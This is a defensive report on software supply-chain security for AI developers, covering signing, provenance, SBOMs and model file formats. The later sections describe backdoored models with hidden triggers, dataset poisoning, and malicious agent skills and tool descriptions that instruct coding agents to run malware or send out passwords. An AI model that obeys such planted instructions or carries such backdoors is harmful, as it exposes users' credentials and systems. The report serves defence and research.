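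Attackers could also exploit the exception for urgent fixes by using a stolen maintainer account to release malware described as a security fix. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* points out that a waiting period cannot distinguish the two. Before skipping the wait, someone should find an advisory that names the fixed version and read what changed in the package. An advisory on the project's own page is weaker evidence than one in an outside database, because the attacker might have written it. But the LiteLLM case shows that the outside database can be days behind, so for a few important packages it is worth reading both.

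Many flaws don't need an urgent fix. For example, a flaw in a testing tool that only processes the company's own files can usually wait three days. A flaw in a LiteLLM gateway exposed to the internet needs fixing sooner, especially if the gateway stores the keys to several AI services. If the developer isn't ready to install the fix, it can take the gateway off the public internet or, as Clark suggests, block requests that contain database commands where their key should be.

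Developers should also be careful about relying on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit when deciding which updates are urgent. Some companies hurry only for flaws on that list, but the LiteLLM flaw was still missing from it on 27 April, the day after the attack.

### If everyone waits

A common objection is that waiting works only because other people don't wait. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that a company that waits uses everyone else as unpaid testers. Other users get hacked, somebody notices, and the registry removes the package before the company installs it. By this argument, if everybody waited a week, the malware would be discovered a week later.

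Woodruff, who made an influential case for waiting periods in November 2025, replied in a discussion thread that carlana started. Woodruff argued that security companies scan new packages when they appear and have a commercial interest in finding malware first. These companies can detect malware before it compromises anyone, and Woodruff cites Trivy and LiteLLM as attacks that such companies detected.

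The evidence only partly supports Woodruff. Callum McMahon reported the LiteLLM malware to PyPI in March after using Claude to help confirm it, according to Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. People had noticed the malware because it crashed their computers. Professionals did better in other cases. Reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine of Telnyx, a researcher at Upwind reported the October release of LiteLLM within half an hour, and StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines, detected the malicious Axios versions and reported them to npm.

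If everyone had waited three days to install updates in March, scanning companies would have had that time to find the LiteLLM malware with hardly anyone exposed, although fewer crashes would have revealed it. Universal waiting would fail only against malware that scanners miss and users would have noticed quickly. Such malware exists, possibly including the LiteLLM malware, but it is probably a small share of the total. A delay would also make attacks less profitable, because a thief who now collects thousands of credentials in two hours would get very few.

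Paterson's complaint that waiting periods are unfair is harder to answer. Companies with security teams set a delay, while a student who types `pip install litellm` at the wrong moment gets the malware. Paterson wants the registries themselves to delay every new release, as Debian does by making packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. This would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods. The registry could also tell all of a package's maintainers about a pending release, and they might notice if none of them had made it.

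Woodruff agrees that such a queue would be the better design but doubts that registries could run one soon, because their staff would have to decide which urgent fixes may skip it, for hundreds of thousands of packages. Until registries have a queue, an AI developer with an internal mirror can help by scanning new releases during its own waiting period and reporting what it finds. It can also help pay for the work. Paterson notes that the foundation that runs PyPI received $1.5 million from Anthropic, partly for supply-chain security.

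## What signatures, build records and component lists prove

A waiting period helps only if somebody finds the malware before the period ends. Signatures and build records let a tool check where a file came from before anyone has examined it. Several malicious releases in 2026 passed that check, so developers need to know what it confirms.

### Signing a file

Signing and checking a file takes four steps:

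1. **Hash.** The publisher computes the file's fingerprint, h = H(file), with a hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.
2. **Sign.** The publisher combines the fingerprint with a secret key to produce a signature, s = Sign(secret key, h).
3. **Publish.** The publisher releases the file and the signature, along with a public key that matches the secret one.
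4. **Verify.** The user's tool hashes the file it received and runs Verify(public key, H(received file), s). This fails if the file has changed or if someone signed it with a different key.

The user also has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. An intruder who can replace a file on a download server can often replace a key stored beside it. A bare checksum, which is a published hash with no signature, has the same weakness. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) points out that a checksum confirms a file's content but not who published it.

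Traditionally, a publisher keeps one secret key for years and has to replace it after any suspected theft, as OpenAI did twice in the spring of 2026.

Sigstore is a free signing service that removes the need to store a private key, which *Verified Builds* describes as a key "nobody wanted to own". When a build pipeline on GitHub is ready to sign a file, GitHub gives it an identity token, a signed note that identifies the repository and the workflow (the file of instructions for one automated job) being run. The pipeline creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore with the token. Sigstore returns a short-lived certificate that ties the key to that workflow. The pipeline signs the file, Sigstore enters the certificate in a public log, and the pipeline deletes the private key.

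The log lets a user confirm years later that the pipeline signed the file while the certificate was valid. Maintainers can also watch the log for signatures they didn't make. However, anyone who can run code inside the workflow can now sign as the project.

### Trusted publishing and build records

Trusted publishing relies on the same kind of identity token. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package, and npm checks that the token matches before accepting an upload. npm also creates a provenance record automatically, except for packages built from private source code, according to GitHub (2025).

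A provenance record is a signed statement, usually in the in-toto format, that contains the file's hash, the source repository and commit, the build platform, and the build settings. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades how far a user can trust such a record. The second and third columns below follow SLSA's *Build* track.

| Level | Requirement | Protects against | Still possible |
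|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Anything |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes | Forging the record |
| 2 | A signed record made by a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build | Tampering during the build |
| 3 | A platform that isolates builds and keeps signing keys away from them | Tampering during the build | Malicious source code, or a corrupt platform |

A level applies to one package and not to its dependencies, so a level 3 package may contain level 0 code.

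A build record is also useful only if someone checks it. SLSA recommends verifying the signature, matching the hash to the file, confirming that the build platform is trusted, and comparing the source and settings with those the user expected. A tool that checks only whether a valid record exists would accept an attacker's package built from the attacker's own repository.

### How malicious TanStack releases got valid records

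The TanStack attack of 11 May 2026, which reached two OpenAI employees' laptops, began with a proposed code change. TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to three weaknesses and says the attacker needed all of them.

The attacker copied TanStack's repository under an unrelated name and proposed a change the next morning. One of TanStack's jobs automatically measured how each proposal affected the size of its packages. It ran even on proposals from strangers, so it ran the attacker's code. The job could not publish, but it could write to a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's jobs share to save time. The code left tampered files there under the label the release job would look for. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it 42 minutes after opening it.

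Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the tampered cache, and the malware searched the computer's memory for the identity token and used it to upload packages directly to npm. A second run repeated this about six minutes later. Together, the runs published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

All these versions carried valid provenance records with the right repository, workflow and branch. The records were accurate because the malware used the token of TanStack's real release job while that job was running.

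Several reports said that the packages had met level 3. SLSA (2026) replied that npm's records reach only level 2, which does not require isolation between builds. A level 3 platform would have stopped one job from poisoning another's cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its levels, but its written requirements do forbid such poisoning. Reaching level 3 on GitHub requires building with a shared workflow, so users must trust whoever controls it.

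An outside researcher reported the malware about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases, although the attack left an obvious sign. The malware had broken the project's tests, so both runs failed and skipped their normal publishing step. An alert for any package published by a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack admits that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

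Removing the packages was slow because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff. In June, GitHub restricted the ability of less trusted jobs to change a shared cache, which closes the path this attacker used.

### Mistral's poisoned package

The worm spread from TanStack to other projects, including Mistral's Python package. Mistral (2026) found that the attack involved one developer's device and did not affect its wider infrastructure. The malicious version, 2.4.6, appeared on PyPI soon after midnight UTC on 12 May and stayed there for about three hours. When loaded on Linux, the package downloaded and started a second program that collected credentials. The worm also published tampered versions of Mistral's npm packages, but those could not run because they pointed to a missing file.

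This release would have failed the check that TanStack's release passed. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), Mistral's repository had no commit, version label or pipeline run for 2.4.6. Mistral normally used trusted publishing, but this upload bypassed it. A tool that accepted only files with a record from Mistral's release pipeline would have rejected it.

The attacker presumably had an older kind of credential that PyPI still accepted. A project that adopts trusted publishing should therefore also delete its stored tokens. GitHub notes that security researchers investigate when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, and users can watch for the same change.

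### When the name on the record misleads

On 1 June, attackers published more than 30 compromised npm packages belonging to Red Hat. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they used a maintainer's account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches. npm accepted the uploads, and their provenance records were valid. Red Hat's protections covered only the main branch, which the attackers never touched. Users could have rejected these packages by accepting only releases built from the main branch. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

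Researchers at Bloom Security found a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. npm identified a trusted repository by its name, but GitHub may let someone else take that name after the owner renames, moves or deletes the repository. The new owner could then add a workflow with the right filename and publish the original maintainer's package without stealing anything. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads, according to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*.

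GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token. npm did not check the number until the repository had published the package once, so the flaw affected only arrangements that maintainers had set up but never used, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains. Bloom carried out the attack on its own package, and the release received a valid record.

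Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new arrangement now expires unless the maintainer publishes through it within 48 hours. An attacker could still take over a repository name, but would have to do so within that time. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

| Case | What the record showed | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
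| TanStack | The right repository, workflow and branch | Did the run that published the package fail? |
| Mistral | No run of the release pipeline | Is there a record from that pipeline? |
| Red Hat | The right repository but a temporary branch | Did the code come from the main branch? |
| npm flaw | A repository with the name npm expected | Does its permanent number match? |

A valid build record shows that a particular pipeline produced this exact file from a particular source, but not that the pipeline was free of malware or under its owner's control. For example, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026.

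### The case for signing anyway

Kalu and Davis argue that a registry's protections do not cover copies of its packages stored elsewhere. PyPI can check who uploads a package, but a company may then copy the package to an internal mirror or carry it on a drive to a network with no internet connection. A signature stays with the file when it is copied. They therefore consider signing important when a package passes through a mirror or cache, though it can be redundant for someone who downloads directly from a well-protected registry.

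Registries also have faults. Kalu and Davis cite RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, which was broken into in 2013 and had a bug, discovered in 2016, that could have let someone replace certain packages.

Their paper is an argument and does not measure how many attacks signatures have stopped. The argument applies well to AI developers, because a developer that follows the usual advice to run an internal mirror creates exactly the gap they describe. Coding agents strengthen the case because they install more packages than any engineer will investigate, while a tool can check every signature. Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies.

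Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) is much more critical of provenance. Its author, a Node.js maintainer whom the Axios attackers also approached, calls it "worse than useless" when an attacker has taken over a maintainer's computer, because it makes malware look credible. This is a fair objection to treating a valid record as proof that software is safe. The Mistral upload shows, though, that provenance can also expose an attacker who has stolen a credential but can't get into the pipeline.

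### Rebuilding the file and approving the release

If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce an identical file, an independent group can check a package by rebuilding it on its own machines and comparing the results. Such a group would not have shared TanStack's poisoned cache, so its copies would have lacked the malware and differed from the published packages. Rebuilding LiteLLM from its genuine source would also have exposed the October release, whose code came from a look-alike repository.

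Rebuilding can't catch malicious code that is already in the genuine source. Many projects would also have to change their builds first, since details such as dates and folder names can make two untampered copies differ.

Requiring a person to approve each release is a different safeguard. Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, in which the pipeline uploads a release to a queue and a maintainer must approve it with a second factor before anyone can install it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining this with trusted publishing. If TanStack had done so, the attacker could only have used the stolen token to add 84 unexpected versions to the queue.

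Maintainers need to apply the setting to every trusted publishing arrangement. A package can have several, and npm accepts an upload that matches any one of them, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). One forgotten arrangement that allows direct publishing would let uploads bypass the queue.

Staged publishing requires only one approver, who may be the person who started the release. Adventures in Nodeland recommends that a second maintainer approve releases of the most popular packages, and argues that this would have stopped the Axios attack. That seems right, since those attackers had taken over one maintainer's computer. At LiteLLM, however, the October attacker had tokens from two engineers. Two-person approval is much stronger if each person has to touch a physical key and no single account can turn off the rule. Two-person approval isn't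 possible for the many packages that have only one maintainer.

### What a component list can answer

Once a developer learns that a package is malicious, it needs to find out where it used that package. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In CycloneDX, one of the two main formats, an entry looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "type": "library",
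  "name": "mistralai",
  "version": "2.4.6",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/mistralai@2.4.6",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "..." }]
}
```

The `purl` line is a standard identifier that combines the registry, name and version, so different tools can recognise the same package. Another part of the file lists each component's dependencies. A developer who has an SBOM for every system can search them all for one identifier in seconds.

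Security tools can also compare these lists with public databases of malicious packages. This helps more with cleanup than prevention. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), the database entry for Mistral's package, appeared at 05:49 UTC on 12 May, about two hours after PyPI removed the package.

An SBOM describes one build, so it goes out of date when someone rebuilds the system or installs a package by hand. It may also be incomplete if the tool that made it read the project's list of packages but did not inspect the finished software. Code that one package has copied from another may not appear under its own name. The malicious TanStack versions fetched part of their code from GitHub rather than npm, so a list of only npm packages would have omitted that part. Laptops and temporary training jobs often have no SBOM at all.

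Suppose an AI developer hears about Mistral's package at 09:00 UTC on 12 May and searches its SBOMs for version 2.4.6. It finds no match, but Mistral's advice is to check lock files, caches, container images and package mirrors as well. The developer does so for four systems:

| System | SBOM | What a closer look finds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-testing service on Linux | Dated 10 May, lists `mistralai` 2.4.5 | The pipeline rebuilt the service at 01:30 on 12 May and installed 2.4.6 | Isolate it and replace every credential it could reach |
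| Chat gateway | Lists LiteLLM but not `mistralai` | LiteLLM connects to Mistral without the package, as its *Security Update* confirms | None |
| Engineer's Mac | None | The command `pip show mistralai` reports 2.4.6 | Remove the package and check for Linux containers that used it |
| Internal mirror | None | It still holds a copy of 2.4.6 | Delete the copy and find out who downloaded it |

Version 2.4.6 was in three of the four places, and the SBOM search found none of them. The testing service is the most urgent, because the malware has probably run there and had more than seven hours to use what it stole. The mirror comes next, because it will keep serving the malicious version even though PyPI has removed it.

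The developer could have found the testing service immediately if its pipeline had made a new SBOM with each build. The mirror's download log would have been a quicker way to search the whole company, provided every laptop and pipeline had to install packages through the mirror.

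## Models, datasets and agent add-ons as dependencies

A developer can hash and sign a model file just like a package, but those checks give less assurance that the file is safe. Some model files run code as soon as a program loads them. Others contain only numbers, but an attacker can set those numbers to make the model misbehave when the attacker wants it to. AI coding agents add further risk because they install dependencies themselves and follow instructions they find while working.

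### When loading a model runs code

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in way of writing objects to a file. A pickle file holds a small program for rebuilding the objects, and that program can call almost any Python function. It normally creates arrays of numbers, but an attacker can add a call that downloads and runs malware when someone loads the file, even if they never use the model.

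Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only a model's arrays and a plain description of their names, sizes and number types, so loading a weights file does not run code from it. PyTorch traditionally used pickle, which can run code when a file is loaded. Its `weights_only` setting, on by default since version 2.6, limits the functions a file may call.

A safe weights file may still come with unsafe code. Models with an unusual design often include their own Python files, and Hugging Face's Transformers library runs those files if an engineer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. A developer that needs such a model should copy the code into its own repository and review it there. If the weights are available only as a pickle file, the developer can convert them to Safetensors on a machine with no credentials or network connection, then copy only the converted file off that machine.

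Hugging Face scans uploads with tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI's database held four million scans by April 2025. Pickle scanners typically list the functions a file would call and look for dangerous ones, so an attacker can try to find a dangerous function the scanner doesn't flag. Researchers have used this method to get hidden payloads past PickleScan, a common scanner.

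A warning on a model's web page also does little to protect a program that downloads the model by name. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code, packages, derived models and web applications for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
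| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged one | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The GitHub count includes a lot of test code. The most-mentioned model is one Hugging Face made for automated tests. The most popular ordinary model, a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, appears in 449 repositories. Other people have fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those have moved to Safetensors.

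The researchers also examined how 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories used the flagged models. They turned each file into a graph that traced the model's name through the program, then searched the graphs for recurring patterns. No pattern included a check of the model's hash or signature. They found 533 places where a program loaded a model with a pickle flaw in a way they considered unsafe. In 272 of these, the program used a function that had no safeguard, and in the other 261, the engineer had left out a safeguard or turned it off.

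The count of 261 probably overstates the danger, because leaving out `weights_only` is safe in recent versions of PyTorch. The study measures how far flagged models have spread, but it can't show whether any of the programs ever ran or how many people the models have harmed. It also relies on the scanner's labels, which cover flaws as well as deliberate attacks.

Developers do worry about pickle. In Nguyen and colleagues' earlier study of security discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, unsafe file loading came up 85 times in the 753 posts the researchers read closely. Only about 1% of all posts contained an obvious security word, so the researchers trained a classifier to find other security discussions. They counted 164 problems and 33 solutions for models, and 77 problems and six solutions for data. The most common category, though, was incompatible software, which many engineers would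 call an ordinary bug. The study covers only public projects, not what a company such as OpenAI discusses internally.

### A clean file with a hidden behaviour

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a popular coding model on thousands of good examples, plus a few hundred in which requests that name a certain bank get code with a subtle security hole. The attacker saves the result as Safetensors, signs it and uploads it. A scanner finds no code in the file, and the signature is valid because the attacker signed it. Ordinary tests of coding ability don't mention the bank, so the model passes those too.

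Testing can't rule out a backdoor in a model. If the trigger is three words in a row from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are eight trillion possibilities, and a developer testing 1,000 a second would need about 250 years to try them all. Some tools look for signs of a trigger inside the model, but none can certify that a model is clean. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) also acknowledges that integrity checks can't exclude backdoors. A developer therefore has to consider who trained a model, and should limit what the model can do. A backdoored coding model does less harm if somebody reviews its code before it goes into a live product.

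An attacker who can change a dataset may be able to plant the same kind of behaviour in any model trained on it. This is easier with some datasets, such as LAION-5B, because they are lists of web links. LAION-5B contains image addresses and captions, and whoever controls an address can replace the image after the list is published. A hash of the list would still match, so the developer needs to hash the images it downloads and keep its own copy. Hugging Face's tool for loading datasets doesn't verify checksums by default, so an engineer has to turn that check on.

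### Signing a model and recording its origins

A large model usually comes as many files: the weights in several parts, the settings, and a tokenizer that splits text into the pieces the model reads. To sign the model, the publisher hashes every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list, for instance with Sigstore. The signature should cover the settings and tokenizer as well as the weights, since a changed setting can alter the model's behaviour. The user should also request the model by its exact revision, because Hugging Face provides the newest revision if the user gives only the model's name.

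An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends the SBOM to cover how a model was made. An ordinary SBOM might list PyTorch but leave out the training data. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate signed records for each training dataset, the training code, the settings, the weights and the software that runs the finished model. A dataset's record includes its source, licence, hash and time of last access. Each record points to the ones it came from, so a developer could find out which of its models used LAION-5B or were trained with a library later found to have a flaw.

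Safronov and colleagues argue that existing formats can't do this reliably. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can list a dataset but don't tie it to the finished weights with a signature. Model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their models, are only prose. This comparison comes from TAIBOM's own designers, who report no practical trial of TAIBOM. They also say they haven't yet worked out how to withdraw trust from everything built on a dataset that turns out to be poisoned.

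Hashing only a sample of a very large dataset, as they suggest, would be a poor defence against a careful attacker. If the developer hashes a random 1% of the dataset's blocks and the attacker changes ten blocks, the chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A training run has to read the data anyway, so the developer may as well hash all of it.

Tan and colleagues propose a gate that models must pass before they reach training or live systems. The gate checks a model's signature, format, scan results and records, then admits it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate holds the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results.

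It calls the claims in these records "verifiable", but a signature only proves that the publisher made a claim about this exact file. Whether anyone can check the claim itself depends on the claim:

| Claim | Can the user check it? |
|---|---|
| These are the files the publisher signed | Yes, with the hashes and signature |
| The weights file contains no code | Yes, by inspecting the format |
| A scanner found nothing | Yes, by running the scanner again |
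| The model scored 80% on a test | Yes, if the test is public |
| The dataset has this hash | Yes, with a copy of the dataset |
| The publisher trained the model on this dataset and nothing else | No, only recorded |
| The model descends from this parent | Partly, by comparing the weights |
| The model has no backdoor | No |

The claim about training data matters most for backdoors and is the hardest to check, because training can't be repeated exactly. A developer can make this claim more reliable for its own models by having the training system automatically write and sign a record of the data it uses. This prevents an engineer from leaving out a dataset by mistake, but an intruder who controls the training system could still omit one.

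### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many questions, collect the package names it invents and publish malware under those names. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

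In the main study of how often models invent package names, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek the same questions and checked the package names against the live registries. The rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the others, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among the leading ones.

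All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach several companies' users by registering just one. Attackers don't seem to have rushed to do this. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, and Churilov found evidence of malware in one. The list of 104 names was accidentally public for most of that time. People registered those names no more often than the rest, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

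Churilov's questions came from the earlier study, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low. The models are also well behind today's best, and they answered without tools, whereas an agent can look up a name before installing it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested agents on a project whose documents didn't name a package it needed, and all seven models worked out the right name every time.

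Checking that a package exists doesn't catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it, so *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a classifier that judges the name and its PyPI details. With this check, small models running on a user's own machine produced code free of invented names in 76% of runs, on 300 prompts that included deliberate attempts to elicit such names. *PackMonitor* (2026) blocks invented names earlier, while the model is writing. An approved list of packages avoids most of the problem, as it does with look-alikes.

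### What coding agents install

Bagmar and Saraf tested a more direct attack, in which somebody edits a project's setup instructions and waits for an agent to follow them. They asked agents to set up booby-trapped Python projects, using nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands. They counted a success only if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing anything. Adding up all nine combinations gives these totals:

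| Trap | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling, such as `tranformers` | 268 of 270 |
| Plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 |
| Error message that suggests a package | 90 of 90 |
| Untrusted registry at a public web address | 30 of 90 |
| Untrusted registry hidden in a list of packages | 25 of 90 |
| Version with a publicly known flaw | 0 of 270 |

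The agents were good at noticing wrong names but often missed wrong sources. Companies often configure their tools to use an extra registry for private packages, so an instruction to add one looks normal.

The harness made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the registry at a public address in all ten runs with GitHub's Copilot CLI and in none with Claude Code. When the registry was on the local machine, Claude Opus 4.8 did better with Claude Code, catching it in all ten runs, compared with only nine of 30 with Copilot. Developers who have tested a model in one harness should retest it before moving to another.

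Telling the agent to be careful helps only with the danger named in the instruction. With OpenAI's Codex, a strict warning about sources raised detection of the hidden registry from 0% to 93%, but the agents still installed the flawed version every time. Asking for a security review afterwards worked well, but the malicious code had already run by then.

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a small program that checks each `pip install` command before it runs. It caught 10 of the 11 traps they tried it on and wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most popular packages on PyPI. But they had built it to catch those traps, and it doesn't check other ways of installing packages, such as `uv sync`. An internal mirror is more reliable because, if the agent's machine can reach only the mirror, an instruction to use an outside registry fails whichever model or command the engineer uses.

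The mirror won't stop an agent from choosing an old version with known flaws. In *YUL* (2026), agents running Anthropic's Opus declared an outdated dependency in 29% of runs, and agents running DeepSeek did so in 39%. Making agents take the newest release would defeat the purpose of the waiting period, so the developer should configure the mirror to block versions with serious known flaws.

### Skills: instructions as a dependency

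A skill is a folder of files that helps an agent do a task. It contains plain-language instructions, usually in a file called `SKILL.md`, and often scripts. The agent reads a short description of each skill when it starts, loads the full instructions when a request seems to match, and runs the scripts if the instructions call for them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public site lists more than 1.6 million skills.

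An attacker can put malware in a skill's scripts, as in any package, or write the attack in English in the skill's instructions. Guo and colleagues describe a skill named `google-workspace` whose instructions listed a program called `openclaw-agent` as a prerequisite and told the agent to download and run it, but the program was malware. A conventional scanner that reads only the scripts would miss this attack.

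Confirmed malicious skills are a small share of the total. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 in a collection of 98,380, and one group was behind more than half of the activity. The sites removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed another 76 on the registry ClawHub, but there wasn't time to review everything the scanner had flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 that hid an attack behind useful functions.

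Scanners for skills exist, but tests of them give very different results. The table shows results from *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which used skills from sources that were not in its own classifier's training data.

| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco, threshold tuned by the researchers | 91% | 55% |
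| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, fixed local settings | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 25% | 50% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Simple word-based classifier | 96% | 62% |

Much of the difference between the Cisco results probably comes from the settings. A strict threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, which matter a great deal when attacks are rare. If the 157 confirmed attacks were the only ones in the collection of 98,380 skills, the first scanner in the table would catch about 143 of them and flag some 54,000 harmless skills. A reviewer would have to open nearly 380 flagged skills for each real attack. *After the Party* (2026) reports that three scanners disagreed on 38% of the OpenClaw registry skills that all three had checked.

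A scanner's measured detection rate also depends on which malicious skills it is tested on. Most of those that Guo and colleagues collected from public sites used the same fake-prerequisite trick, so a scanner that detects this trick scores well on them. For variety, they generated thousands more, keeping only those that did something harmful when a real agent ran them in an isolated environment. The best specialised scanner caught 98.4% of attacks in code but did far worse on attacks in plain language. The share caught by VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, varied by up to 66 percentage points depending on which skills they tested it on.

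Running a skill may reveal more than reading it. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a system that runs each skill in a fake environment containing bait. If something suspicious happens, the system checks whether it also happens without the skill and whether the advertised task requires it. In its developers' tests, the system caught nearly all harmful skills and rarely flagged harmless ones, while rival scanners based on language models flagged 43 to 54% of the harmless skills. The system might still miss a skill that waits a month before attacking.

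### Limits on skills and tool servers

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a skill written without malicious intent can also be dangerous if it has too many permissions. For example, if a skill for tidying notes is allowed to run any command, an attacker could hide an instruction in a note to make the agent run a harmful one.

In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) tested defences at several stages of a skill's life. When an agent was choosing a skill, fake badges and endorsements led it to pick a malicious one in 68 of 149 cases. Removing such claims from the descriptions cut this to 13. While skills ran, a monitor that tracked sensitive data from one tool to the next blocked 200 of 250 simulated attacks. It missed the other 50 because the model had paraphrased the data, which the monitor then failed to recognise. Keeping secrets away from any agent that can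 send messages outside the company avoids this problem.

Updates need a separate check, because a skill may be harmless when a company approves it and malicious a month later. Badhe and colleagues tested a check that compares each new version's permissions, tools, publisher and instructions with the old version's. At the default setting, it caught all 100 malicious updates but flagged 37 of 100 harmless ones. A looser setting still caught every malicious update and flagged only five harmless ones. However, the researchers chose that setting using the same 200 updates, so it may do worse on new ones.

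These results concern skills, but much the same reasoning applies to tool servers, which are programs that give an agent extra abilities, such as searching a database or sending email. They usually do this through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A tool server sends the agent a plain-language description of each tool, which the agent reads alongside the user's request. A false description could include an instruction to send a password whenever the agent uses the tool.

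A company that runs a tool server on its own machines can pin the version like any other package. If another company hosts the server, that company can change the code and the tool descriptions at any time, and the customer has no version to pin. The customer can save a hash of the descriptions when it approves the server and block the connection if they change. The hash won't reveal a change in the code behind an unchanged description, so the customer should also give the server a credential that opens only the data it needs.

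## SOC 2 and ISO certificates: what auditors test and how far to rely on them

OpenAI's suppliers must have an independent audit every year, and a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is the usual way to show it. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant tests a company's controls (specific, checkable safeguards) against criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Unlike a questionnaire, the report gives the customer evidence from someone other than the vendor. But the vendor chooses and pays the accountant, and decides which of its systems the accountant will examine.

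### From description to opinion

The company begins by describing the system it wants examined, including the service it sells, the software and people that run it, and the vendors it relies on. It then chooses among five categories of criteria. Security covers keeping out unauthorized people, and almost every report includes it. Availability covers whether the service stays up as promised, and processing integrity covers whether it handles data completely and correctly. Confidentiality covers business secrets, such as the grading instructions an AI developer sends to a labelling firm. Privacy covers personal information.

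A labelling firm examined on security alone and a cloud host examined on all five categories can both advertise "SOC 2". Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, objects to the phrase "SOC 2 certification" partly for this reason. In an interview for the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Pawlicki describes SOC 2 as an examination that ends in an accountant's opinion, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

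The criteria are broad, and each company writes its own controls to meet them. One company may require hardware keys at sign-in, while another accepts codes from a phone. The auditor judges whether the chosen controls are sufficient to meet the criteria, then tests them.

A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date, so a company could pass the day after buying a vendor-review system. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year, which makes it much more useful to a customer.

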